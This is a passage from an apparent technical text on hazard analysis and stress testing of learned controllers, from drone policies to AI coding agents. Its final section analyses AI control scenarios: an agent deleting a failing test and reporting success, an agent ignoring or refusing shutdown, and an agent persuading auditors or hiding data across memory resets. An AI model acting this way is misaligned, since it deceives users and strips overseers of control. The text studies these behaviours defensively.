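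Named features can give guide words such as "early" a clear reference point. In one failed attempt to pick up a bowl, the feature for "gripper closing next" became active, but the one for "gripper near the bowl" never did. An analyst could record this as an early decision to close the gripper, because the second feature was inactive. The researchers also track how often features switch on and off, which corresponds to the guide word "intermittent".

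A feature could accompany a movement without contributing to it, so Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of holding features at a high value while the robot operated. In simulation with the OpenVLA model, this moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. For those 12, the share of steps with the named movement rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. With another model, π0.5, the arm moved along the named axis but in the opposite direction, so an analyst who assumed that raising a feature would produce more of the named movement would have been wrong.

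The same features detected simulated π0.5 failures about as well as the full activity of the layers, and raised false alarms on 3% of successful attempts, compared with 6% for the full activity. Explaining the failures was harder. A language model that wrote a diagnosis from the features named the right failure type in 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. On a physical robot, the main detectors' results were too uncertain to rule out chance. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9–14% of its frames showed the failure.

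Larger parts of a network could also serve as nodes. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied six robot policies, some of which have separate parts for interpreting images and instructions and for generating actions. They recorded a policy's activity during one task and inserted it while the policy attempted another. In one model, SmolVLA, inserting activity into the action part sent the arm to the wrong place, while inserting it into the vision-language part mostly made the robot stall. This division is less clear in the other models. Still, designers built these parts separately, so "goal selection" and "movement generation" are more plausible nodes than single weights.

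The experiment also revealed a possible hazard. In simulation, π0.5 followed the inserted task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the scene was different. When Grant and colleagues repeated this on a physical arm and moved the object 10–15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials. Without the insertion, it went to the new position, so the trials show that the inserted activity contained a fixed location, not that the robot normally ignores where objects are. The effect was much weaker in two other models, at 52% and 57%.

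Features share some of the problems of weights. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature had no effect in 28–92% of the concept-task combinations they tried, depending on the model, which suggests that several features often do the same job. A list of features can also omit information essential to the model's performance. When Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's internal activity with an autoencoder's approximation averaged over the 50 positions that represent its planned actions, average task success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the approximation's error was at most 5%.

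A feature list can also vary from one autoencoder to another. When Ahmed and colleagues fitted two autoencoders to OpenVLA from different random starts, the two autoencoders shared only 81–83% of their named features. Behaviour would also go unnamed if nobody had prepared a concept for it, and it could include a hazard the team had overlooked.

For the drone, features are more likely to help explain a known hazard than to provide a full set of nodes. If the team found a feature that activated near trees, it could check when the feature activated on flights where the drone braked late. If it activated late, that would suggest a problem with the simulated branches or the LiDAR data. If it activated in good time and the drone still braked late, the reward or the discount factor would be a more likely cause. In either case, the team would need to test the suspected cause by correcting it, retraining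 the policy and repeating the flights, because the feature might have activated alongside the fault without causing it.

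## Testing a high-dimensional space of operating conditions

A worksheet entry such as "LiDAR readings arrive late" is only a suggestion until it is tested. In a perturbation test, engineers deliberately change a condition, such as by delaying the readings, then run the policy and measure results such as clearance. They may find that the deviation is harmless, or they may discover one that nobody proposed, as when the delivery drone swerved too hard in medium wind.

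Testing cannot replace the list, because a test varies only what somebody has put into the simulator. If the simulated forest has no footpaths, no number of flights will show how the drone behaves above one. The team needs the list to decide what to vary, and the test results to correct it.

Senczyszyn and colleagues name eight kinds of perturbation. Setting them beside the drone worksheet exposes gaps in both:

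| Perturbation | Range | Related worksheet entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Standard deviation of 0 to 0.5 | Distances read too long or too short |
| Blocked sensor | 0 to 50% of the field of view | A tree or branch is missing from the data |
| Sensor delay | 0 to 5 frames | Readings arrive late |
| Motor lag | 0 to 5 time steps | None |
| Motor noise | Standard deviation of 0 to 0.5 | None |
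| Wind | 0 to 40 mph (18 m/s) | Drone turns too gently |
| Fog | Density of 0 to 1 | Confidence is higher in fog than in clear air |
| Moving obstacles | Not stated | None |

The worksheet has no entry for the motors or for moving obstacles. The eight perturbations do not include mirrored LiDAR data or an orange tent placed away from the delivery mat.

### The size of a full grid

Testing every combination of perturbations takes a lot of computing, even with only a few levels of each. With eight perturbations at five levels each, there are 5⁸ = 390,625 conditions. At 20 runs per condition, that makes about 7.8 million runs. If each run takes 30 seconds of computing, one machine would need more than seven years.

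All of those runs would use the same arrangement of trees, starting speed and direction of approach. Testing five levels of each would multiply the total by 125, to almost a billion runs.

Engineers often shrink such a grid by pairwise testing, which requires only that every pair of levels occurs together at least once. Eight perturbations form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of levels, so there are 700 combinations to cover. A single condition covers 28 of them, one for each pair, so the team needs at least 700/28 = 25 conditions. (The true minimum is a little higher, because 25 conditions are enough for at most six perturbations.)

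| Coverage | Fewest possible conditions | Runs at 20 per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Every level once | 5 | 100 |
| Every pair of levels | 25 | 500 |
| Every set of three levels | 125 | 2,500 |
| Full grid | 390,625 | 7,812,500 |

Pairwise testing can miss failures that need three disturbances at once. For example, the drone might hit a tree only when half its view is blocked, its readings are five frames late and the wind is at its strongest. There are 7,000 three-way combinations, and a set of 40 conditions covers at most 2,240 of them, or 32%.

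Even the full grid omits conditions between its levels, so tests at 10 and 20 mph would miss a fault that appears only at 15 mph. The grid also treats wind as constant, but a gust halfway through a turn may be far more dangerous than a steady wind of the same strength.

### What the drone tests found

Senczyszyn and colleagues propose a grid search that concentrates on critical regions, but their published results cover only wind and the number of trees in the obstacle-avoidance test.

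| Obstacle | Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One tree | None | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| One tree | 9 m/s | 55% |
| One tree | 18 m/s | 40% |
| Three trees | None | 90% |

They report using 20 runs for the calm tests and for the test at 9 m/s, and the other percentages are also consistent with 20 runs. They report no test that combines the three trees with wind.

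The most important result is that the drone broke the minimum separation of 0.25 m in calm air with one tree, even though every run succeeded. This is hazard H-1 on the researchers' list, and an analyst who looked only at the success rate would have missed it. The researchers do not say how often it happened or how close the drone came.

The researchers conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with obstacles that do not vary in size and wind up to 4.5 m/s. Their results do not support this. At 4.5 m/s the success rate was 95%, which would mean one failure in 20 runs, and the drone broke the separation constraint even with no wind. The conclusion is also limited to obstacles that do not vary in size, but trees in a forest do. The results suggest that performance drops sharply somewhere between 4.5 and 9 m/s, which is a good reason to run more tests in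 that range.

Senczyszyn and colleagues added 3 million training steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results of retraining for later work.

### How much 20 runs can show

A policy can complete 20 runs without a failure and still fail fairly often. If each run independently fails with probability $p$, the probability of 20 successes is $(1-p)^{20}$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

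$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

A drone that fails 14% of the time would pass every run in about one of every 20 20-run tests. Twenty successes in 20 runs therefore rule out failure rates above about 14% with one-sided 95% confidence, but they don't rule out a rate of 5% or 10%.

Success rates near 50% are estimated even less precisely. The drone's 11 successes in 20 at 9 m/s are compatible with a true success rate of about 32% to 77%, and its 8 in 20 at 18 m/s with 19% to 64%. These ranges overlap so much that we can't tell from these tests whether the drone does worse at 18 m/s than at 9 m/s. The fall from 19 successes to 11 between 4.5 and 9 m/s is much less likely to be due to chance.

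The number of runs needed grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls:

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 14% | 20 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

If one run fails, the number of runs needed to bound the failure rate at 1% rises from 299 to 473. The calculation also assumes that the test flights are a fair sample of flights in service. However many times the team flies past the same tree, those runs give almost no information about other trees.

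Small samples are a particular problem in a large grid. With 20 runs per condition, about 36% of the conditions with a true failure rate of 5% would show no failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

A team can use the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, instead of spreading runs evenly. Adaptive stress testing does this by training a second learning algorithm to control the environment to make the policy fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses the method to look for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. A disturbance can be anything random in the simulator, such as a gust, a sensor error or a turn by another aircraft.

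At each time step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance $x$ in state $s$ and receives a score:

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without failure} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed bonus for causing a failure. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failing, so the algorithm can distinguish a near miss from a clear pass. The last term is higher for more likely disturbances. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the total is higher for sequences that are likely as a whole.

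Suppose the crosswind changes once a second and is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 m/s. The drone hits a tree after either one gust of 9 m/s and two calm seconds, or three successive gusts of 3 m/s. Ignoring a constant common to both, the penalty is 9²/(2 × 3²) = 4.5 points for the single strong gust and 1.5 points for the three moderate gusts. The difference is 3 points, so the moderate gusts are e³, or about 20, times as likely. The algorithm would report the moderate gusts, which an engineer who tested only strong gusts might never try.

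The bonus $R_E$ has to be large enough for a collision to score higher than a near miss. With $R_E = 0$, a calm flight that misses the tree by 1 m scores −1 and the collision scores −1.5, so the search would select a flight with no failure. With $R_E = 100$, the collision scores 98.5.

Lee and colleagues search with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeats four steps:

1. Start from the beginning of a run and follow the disturbances that have scored best so far, with a bonus for those the search has rarely tried.
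2. Add a new disturbance at the end of that branch.
3. Complete the run with random disturbances.
4. Use the final score to update the estimates along the branch.

The method needs no access to the policy's internals or the simulator's state. The algorithm can choose the seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly. Lee and colleagues had to work without such access when they tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, because the software was compiled and its state was hidden. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) extends the approach to networks that steer from camera images, and disturbs the images instead of simulating gusts.

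*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) points out that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other failure. The bound applies to each failure sequence individually, not to their combined probability. A thousand other sequences, each half as likely, would together be 500 times as likely as the most likely one. The bound also fails if the search has missed the most likely failure, which is hard to rule out in a large simulator.

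*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that adaptive stress testing tends to find failures that no controller could have avoided, and to find the same types repeatedly. When the researchers built knowledge of driving into the search, it found a larger and more varied set of failures. A drone team might similarly lower the score of any collision that full braking could not have prevented.

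### Genetic search through episodes

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, search through whole episodes, which are the sequences of states and actions from the start of a run to its end. Their tool, STARLA, uses a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. It works as follows:

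1. Run the policy from random starting states to create the first population.
2. Score each episode by its total reward, its predicted probability of containing a safety fault, and the policy's certainty about its actions.
3. Cut two episodes at similar states and exchange the parts that follow.
4. Change a state slightly in some episodes, such as the angle of a pole the policy is balancing, and run the policy from there.
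5. Keep the episodes that do best on each score and return to step 2, for up to 10 generations.
6. Run the most promising episodes to check that the policy really behaves that way and fails.

The search favours low reward, a high fault probability and low certainty. Reward alone is not enough because a safety fault can earn a high reward. A separate model, trained on earlier episodes, predicts the fault probability. Certainty is the average gap between the probabilities of the chosen action and the next most likely one. If the gap is small, a slight change could alter what the policy does.

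In step 3, two states count as similar if the network assigns nearly the same value to every available action. The policy could then plausibly, though not certainly, move from the first part of one episode into the second part of another. If the policy departs from the expected actions in step 6, STARLA replaces the state the policy observes with the one in the planned episode and tries again. The stated justification is that real sensors are imperfect. Some of the failures may therefore occur only when there is a small sensor error, and a hazard team should record that condition with them.

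### Failures found with a fixed budget

Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on two standard control problems. In Cart-Pole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart. In Mountain Car, it rocks an underpowered car back and forth to climb a hill.

| Problem | Runs | Faulty episodes: STARLA | Faulty episodes: random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole, first population free | 5,441 | 2,367 | 1,789 |
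| Cart-Pole, all runs counted | 6,941 | 2,861 | 2,291 |
| Mountain Car, first population free | 2,948 | 466 | 390 |
| Mountain Car, all runs counted | 4,448 | 657 | 591 |

When the researchers counted every run, the advantage was 25% for Cart-Pole and 11% for Mountain Car. The policies were also weak. Random testing found a fault in about a third of Cart-Pole episodes, whereas a policy close to release should fail far less often.

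Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used policies that failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests. They added a lunar lander and a walking humanoid robot to the two control problems, and counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure. These are averages over 20 trials:

| Method | Cart-Pole | Lunar lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
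|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | Over 96,000 | 4,008 |
| Prior random testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

On Cart-Pole and the lunar lander, random testing beat all four established methods. MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and QD rely heavily on the reward to guide their search. Every successful Cart-Pole run earned exactly 500 points, so the reward did not show which runs had nearly failed. On the lunar lander, some safe landings earned low rewards and misdirected the search. Low rewards did surround the failures in Mountain Car, where MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests. That figure appears to exclude the 2,000 successful runs the researchers gave MDPFuzz as preparation.

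Prior random testing, the researchers' own method, begins with engineers stating where they expect the task to be hardest, such as at high starting speeds. It then places each test far from the previous ones while favouring the region they expect to be hard. It needed less than half as many tests as random testing on all four problems, although its advantage over CureFuzz and QD on the humanoid could be due to chance.

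These results support combining the hazard list with the search, because the list records where engineers expect trouble. But those expectations can be wrong. In Mountain Car, the researchers expected failures near the bottom of the valley, but the failures were some way up the right-hand slope. The method could still find them because it spread the remaining tests evenly.

### Predicting failures before running them

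A surrogate is a cheap model that predicts whether a test will fail, so that the team can save the simulator for promising cases. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, built one from the records that reinforcement learning produces during training. It learns how the environment changes and how the policy acts, then generates several imagined episodes for each proposed test. The score for a test configuration $c$ is

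$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t q_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t}$$

Here $K$ is the number of imagined episodes, $q_{k,t}$ is the probability that episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the predicted chance of failure if it does. Suppose an imagined flight has a 25% chance of ending early, in which case failure is 80% likely, and a 75% chance of ending later, in which case failure is 20% likely. Its score is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. Xu and colleagues use the score only to rank tests, because they trained the model on extra failures and its probabilities may therefore be too high.

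They gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted failures that were not already in the training log:

| Task | Random testing | Best earlier surrogate | DreamTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 0.5 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 4 at most | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| Driving a simulated track | Under 1 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

These figures are for groups of ten surrogates, each with its best search method. The improvement over earlier surrogates was statistically significant for parking and driving but not for the humanoid. The count of 50 runs excludes the 5,099 to 12,000 episodes in the training log. A team that trained its own policy would already have a log, but an outside assessor might not.

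Old logs can mislead because the policy keeps learning after an episode is recorded. When Xu and colleagues repeated the parking tests with the final policy, more than half of the tests recorded as failures passed, and 20 that had passed now failed. A hazard team should therefore repeat any logged failure with the final policy before adding it to the analysis.

A search targets failures, so its failure rate can't be used to estimate the rate in service. DreamTest's best parking search found new failures in 29% of its runs, while the final policy failed in 1.4% of the logged configurations that the researchers repeated. A team needs searches to find hazards and a separate random sample to estimate how often they occur. With 10,000 runs, it might use 800 for a pairwise set of 40 conditions, 3,000 for flights drawn at random from the expected operating conditions, and the rest for searches.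 If all 3,000 random flights passed, the team could rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, provided the simulator was accurate.

### Grouping failures into hazards

A search can return hundreds of versions of the same crash. Xu and colleagues counted a failure as new if its configuration, rounded to four decimal places, differed from each known failure in at least one value, so moving a tree by a millimetre could produce a "new" failure.

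To check whether the failures really differed, they recorded how each one unfolded, using the car's position for parking, the height of the torso for the humanoid and the distance from the centre of the road for driving. They then grouped the recordings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each one to the nearest of $k$ average patterns. Because the analyst chooses $k$, they repeated the comparison for every value from 2 to 40.

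In the driving tests, about 37 of the 50 runs failed with a genetic search, but 33 of these exactly repeated known failures. The other four or so fell into about one group. Choosing the highest-ranked tests from a fresh pool produced 12 new failures in about five groups.

Xu and colleagues treat the groups only as a proxy for root causes. Two drones may follow the same path into a tree, one because of late LiDAR readings and the other because of a slow motor. An analyst should examine several failures from each group, remove the disturbances one at a time to see which are necessary, and then match the result to the hazard list. In an invented example, 40 failures of the delivery drone might reduce to four entries:

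| Behaviour | Failures | Disturbance needed | Hazard | Effect on the analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns, then drifts into the tree | 23 | Wind above 7 m/s | H-1 | Confirms "turns too gently" |
| Flies straight into the tree | 9 | Sensor delay of at least 4 frames | H-1 | Confirms "readings arrive late" |
| Tumbles after a sharp turn | 6 | Wind and motor lag together | H-3 | Adds motor lag to the worksheet |
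| Circles until time runs out | 2 | None | H-2 | Adds circling as a deviation |

The group sizes reflect which conditions the search covered, so they are a poor guide to priority. The two circling flights occurred without any disturbance, so circling could happen on an ordinary delivery.

### Judging a test without a correct answer

Every automated test needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether the result is acceptable. Nobody can supply the correct motor command for every moment of a flight, so the rule cannot rely on comparing the controller's commands with correct ones and must use another criterion.

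Even with a threshold on the whole system, the team has to decide which outcomes count as failures. Lin and colleagues treat a Cart-Pole run as a failure if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. Zolfagharian and colleagues judge failure only by the cart's position, because they consider leaving the track dangerous and a falling pole a normal end to the run.

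Metamorphic testing, which *Gimitest* (2026) lists among the common ways to test these policies, compares the results of two related tests. The engineer need not know the right result for either, only how a change in the test should affect it. For the drone, useful relations might include:

| Change to the test | Expected effect | Possible innocent exception |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the trees, wind and target | The path is mirrored | The drone's sensors or rotors are not symmetrical |
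| Rotate the whole scene by 90 degrees | The path rotates with it | Low sun affects one direction |
| Add a tree 50 m behind the drone | No change | The tree blocks a navigation signal |
| Remove one of three trees | The drone still gets past | The new gap invites a riskier route |

Suppose the drone passes a tree with 0.6 m to spare but clears the mirrored tree by only 0.3 m. Both flights respect the 0.25 m limit, but the difference shows a weakness on one side, where a slightly stronger wind could create a hazard. Comparing the flights would not expose a fault that made the drone hit both trees in the same way, so the team still needs the 0.25 m limit.

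Policies may violate the last relation in the table. Lin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a policy can succeed at a difficult task and fail at an easier one. Such a pair of results is especially useful because success with three trees suggests that the drone was physically capable of getting past two.

The team can also compare two policies. Lee and colleagues describe a differential version of adaptive stress testing, which runs two simulators in parallel and searches for disturbances that make one system fail but not the other. They used it to compare ACAS X with TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that ACAS X was designed to replace. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) describes the search's score as the usual score for the first system plus a reversed score for the second. It builds on this kind of search to help people judge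 which of two robots is more capable.

A failure found this way was avoidable, at least by the other policy, which helps with the problem Corso and colleagues identified. But the search excludes any situation in which both policies fail. If a drone's old and new policies were trained in the same simulator, and it had no thin branches, both may hit one, and the search would exclude that case.

### Simulator errors and blind spots in the score

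Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes an accurate simulator and may miss rare cases. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* describes a common dilemma in which a simulator is either too simple to give robust evidence or too complex to run often enough.

A search for failures can make simulator errors more prominent. If the simulator exaggerates how far certain gusts push the drone, random tests may seldom include those gusts, but the search will concentrate on them. Engineers can detect such false failures by rerunning the failed tests in a more detailed simulator or in a netted flight hall. They should also rerun some of the tests the drone passed, especially near misses, because the simulator may have hidden a real failure by making the air too smooth or the branches too easy to detect.

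Errors in the assumed probabilities could also make the search rank the wrong failure first. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent from one time step to the next, given the state of the simulator, but real gusts often persist for several seconds. In the earlier example, that persistence would make three moderate gusts in a row more likely than calculated.

A surrogate adds another approximation. DreamTest's predicted actions accounted for 82% of the variation in the real actions for parking but only 64% for driving, where the policy works from camera images. The simulator checks every test that the surrogate recommends, so false alarms only waste time, but it never checks the tests that the surrogate wrongly ranks as safe.

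A search also misses hazards that its score does not measure. Lee and colleagues give every failure the same bonus, so after finding one collision, a search would favor more probable collisions rather than more severe ones. A search that counted only failed missions would have found no hazard in the drone's calm flights past a single tree, although the drone flew too close to the tree.

Running more tests with the same score may not reveal the failures a search has missed. QD missed a group of Cart-Pole failures that began with the cart near one end of the tested range of positions. Lin and colleagues thought it would have difficulty finding them even with extra tests, because it concentrates on variations of failures it has already found. A team can reduce the risk of missing failures by running a separate search for each hazard, with clearance as the score for H-1, distance from the target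 for H-2 and recovery time for H-3. It should also have someone watch a random sample of successful flights. A viewer might notice the drone hovering outside a bedroom window, which would not affect any of those three scores.

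## Identifying hazards in general-purpose AI agents

The delivery drone flies one kind of mission and controls four motors, whereas a language-model agent might repair a program for one user and compare insurance plans for the next. The agent's policy is a large language model, a neural network that takes text as input and produces text as output. Ordinary software, called a scaffold, connects the model to tools such as a command line, a file editor and a web browser. When the model outputs a command, the scaffold runs it and adds the result to the model's input as text.

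A general-purpose agent is still a learned controller, but unlike the drone, it has no fixed mission phases to serve as nodes, because each request starts a new kind of mission. The guide word "more" also means little when applied to the words of a command, because text has no scale like a motor command's range from zero to full power. One short command can also run thousands of lines of code that somebody else wrote. The team therefore has to apply guide words to a command's effects, such as the files it changes, the computers it contacts and the permissions it uses.

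The agent's operating envelope is also open-ended. Engineers could list wind, fog and sensor delay for the drone, but an agent may encounter any text, including text written to mislead it. In practice, the agent's tools and permissions set the limits, and the agent may be able to change those limits. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) uses public material from AI companies to describe a typical internal coding agent, which can read the code of its own safeguards and is technically capable of trying to change them. The neural autopilot in the formation-flight study had no such access to its runtime filter.

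### Behaviour guidelines as a partial specification

The intent behind an agent's behaviour comes from at least three places. Training feedback favours some responses over others, developers write guidelines for how the model should behave, and the user makes a request. (OpenAI calls its guidelines the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.)

These sources can disagree. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a software library, and one test fails afterwards. The agent deletes the test and reports that every test passes.

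| Source of intent | Relevant content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training feedback | A higher score when all remaining tests pass | No deviation |
| User's request | "Update the library to version 2.4" | Unclear; the library is up to date and the user did not mention tests |
| Written guidelines | Be honest about completed work | Deviation; the report is misleading |

In this case, reviewers can identify the fault only by comparing the agent's behavior with its guidelines. Guidelines work well for this when they prohibit something outright, such as deceiving the user, or rank conflicting instructions, but less well for matters of degree. For example, an instruction to stay within the scope of a task does not define the scope, and updating one library sometimes requires changes to another. Two careful reviewers could therefore disagree about whether an agent's extra change was in scope.

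Guidelines also describe what the developers want, which may differ from what training produced, so the team has to test the agent's behaviour against each guideline. Guidelines are therefore a partial specification, closer to a list of required outcomes and limits than to a design, and the team has to add the details for each task.

Carlucci and colleagues show how to examine an incomplete document of this kind. They combined companies' published safety frameworks with other public documents and regulations, and treated the result as an early design concept for a typical AI developer. For each control, they looked for who exercises it, what it acts on and what feedback comes back. This produced about 50 points on completeness and consistency. Four controls had no named owner, including the authority to pause or restrict a model, although the documents did name a role that could approve temporary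 deployment before a full audit. The researchers claim only that outsiders cannot identify the missing owners, who may exist inside companies.

A team could examine behaviour guidelines in the same way. For the guideline "stop when the user asks", the team would record how the agent receives the request, who would notice if the agent carried on, and what that person could do about it.

### Which established methods to use

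Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. Their review was for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform at least as well as people on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They chose ten techniques from more than 100 and strongly recommended three of them: risk taxonomies, risk matrices and the Delphi technique, a procedure for combining expert forecasts. They gave STPA the lowest of their three grades, "encouraged", and did not include HAZOP. The researchers based these grades on their own judgement rather than on a trial of the methods.

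They also excluded methods for helping people perform routine tasks reliably, because they saw no routine task at these companies in which a mistake could cause a catastrophe. They advised companies to reconsider these methods if employees began overseeing dangerous AI systems. Staff who review agents' code and activity now do similar work, so methods for studying human error are worth reconsidering.

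Carlucci and colleagues rejected HAZOP because it assumes well-defined nodes with a clear intent and does not deal with adversaries. This is a good reason not to use HAZOP on an entire AI company, but a weaker objection to using guide words on a single task, because a team can write down what the task is meant to do.

### STPA on an agent inside an AI company

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) analysed an agent that runs experiments for researchers at an AI company. The agent can read from and write to a code repository and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Mylius took the scenario from Korbak and colleagues' sketch of a safety argument that relies on AI control, which means adding safeguards that should prevent harm even if the model is trying to cause it.

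The control structure includes people, models and ordinary software. A scaffold passes users' requests to the agent and sends the agent's solutions for checking. One checker is a less capable model that the company trusts. Another is a second copy of the agent, which might collude with the original. A human auditor inspects solutions, and a trusted model can edit suspicious code. The developers who maintain the safeguards, called the blue team, can shut down the deployment.

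Mylius reports 18 hazards and pursues one, in which the agent sends sensitive data outside the company. He then develops one loss scenario for each of four unsafe control actions:

| Unsafe control action | Loss scenario | Contributing cause |
|---|---|---|
| Blue team delays a shutdown after an attempt to take data | Pressure to finish research overrides the shutdown procedure | Security staff lack authority over research managers |
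| Scaffold's reset of the agent's memory is ineffective | A bug leaves some information in place | Nobody verifies that the reset worked |
| Scaffold's request for an audit returns "trustworthy" for a malicious solution | The agent persuades the auditor | Nobody checks the auditor's decision |
| Agent uses file storage to keep information across resets | It makes small changes to files it may edit | Code review does not look for such patterns |

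The first scenario shows what STPA can add, because no test of the model would reveal that the security staff lack the authority to stop it.

However, two of the entries do not fit the four STPA types well. In the second row, the scaffold gave the reset command, but it had no effect. Leveson and Thomas would consider this in the last step of STPA, as a safe command that is not carried out. In the third row, the scaffold was right to request an audit, and the fault was in the answer. "The scaffold releases a malicious solution" would be a clearer unsafe action. Both scenarios are still useful, but the four types alone probably did not lead the analyst to them.

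Mylius concludes that the analysis identified factors that Korbak and colleagues could address to strengthen their safety argument. This is a modest result, since they never intended their sketch to be exhaustive. Mylius does not list which factors were new, and no second team analysed the same system without STPA. He accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The study shows that an analyst can use STPA to find specific technical and organisational causes in such a system. It also proposes that STPA would improve companies' safety arguments and make it easier to delegate analysis to language models, but it does not demonstrate either benefit.

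To illustrate the effort involved, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that, if corrected early, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That trial concerned the reliability of online services, not AI. Mylius suggests a similar trial at an AI company, in which one or two analysts would compare their results with the hazards the company had already identified.

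### Prompts for causes of lost control

Once a team has written "the blue team shuts the agent down too late", it has to work out why that might happen. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, provide prompts for this step. They model a simple loop in which a person controls a system that contains an AI, then describe 16 ways that features of the AI could undermine one part of the loop. The examples in the last column are illustrative:

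| Part of the loop | Possible cause | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Person's decisions | People depend on the AI too much to restrict it | Managers leave it running because a product launch depends on it |
| Person's decisions | The AI acts faster than a person can respond | It finishes a harmful change before anyone reads the alert |
| Person's understanding | The AI is more capable than people think | Engineers built its sandbox to contain a weaker model |
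| Person's understanding | The AI behaves well only when it recognises a test | It stays within its permissions during evaluation but not in service |
| AI system | The AI follows only commands that suit its own goals | It accepts new tasks but ignores a request to stop |
| Command channel | The AI rejects a genuine command as coming from an impostor | It refuses a shutdown order from an authorised engineer |

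(A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems.) Unlike guide words, these prompts suggest causes instead of deviations. They are useful for a language model, whose beliefs and goals an analyst cannot read directly.

In one of the 16 scenarios, the AI understands the system better than the person does and refuses a command because obeying it would create a hazard. Refusing prevents one loss but also shows that people can no longer control the system, so a team should record the two effects separately.

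Barrett and colleagues demonstrated the prompts on one hypothetical agent that reads chat messages for an intelligence agency and flags planned bombings. They found the prompts straightforward to use and many of them relevant. But they had written both the prompts and the example, and they did not compare the results with those of analysts working without prompts. They called the table preliminary and covered only the operating phase. They also excluded both interactions among several agents and deliberate subversion of the controls by people.

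### Eight hazards of internal coding agents

Carlucci and colleagues also applied STPA to their typical developer. Their control structure has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and a coding agent that changes the company's code. They focus on two losses, the theft of intellectual property and the loss of human control over code or infrastructure. Their eight hazards are:

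| No. | Hazard |
|---|---|
| 1 | The agent has more permissions than its task requires |
| 2 | People use its output without effective independent checks |
| 3 | Only automated filters examine critical monitoring data before it reaches a person |
| 4 | The safeguards do not match the model's capabilities or autonomy |
| 5 | The task goes beyond the conditions in which the company validated the agent |
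| 6 | The agent acts faster than overseers can detect and stop it |
| 7 | The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it |
| 8 | Other systems depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or reversal |

A team can look for most of these hazards without knowing what the agent should do next. It can look for the first by comparing the agent's permissions with a description of the task.

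The sixth needs a clearer limit. The researchers require the delay in detection and intervention to be "shorter than the AI system's operational velocity", which compares a time with a speed. A more practical rule is that overseers must be able to stop any irreversible action before the agent completes it. In the public material, human review happens about 30 minutes after an interaction ends. An agent that issued one command every two seconds could issue 900 more in that time, so a company with this delay would need an automatic block for irreversible actions.

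The researchers derived 22 unsafe control actions from seven control actions. They had a language model generate about 250 loss scenarios and a second instance group them into 35 types. They warn that using the model may have influenced which scenarios they considered.

None of the 22 unsafe actions involves stopping too soon or continuing too long. One possible addition is the engineer restricting the agent's permissions during an investigation but restoring them before it ends.

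They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which looks for ways that ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. It suggested four ways that working safeguards could weaken:

- Permission exceptions accumulate while staff remove unused alerts and review more code in the same time.
- A new model replaces the one for which engineers calibrated the monitors.
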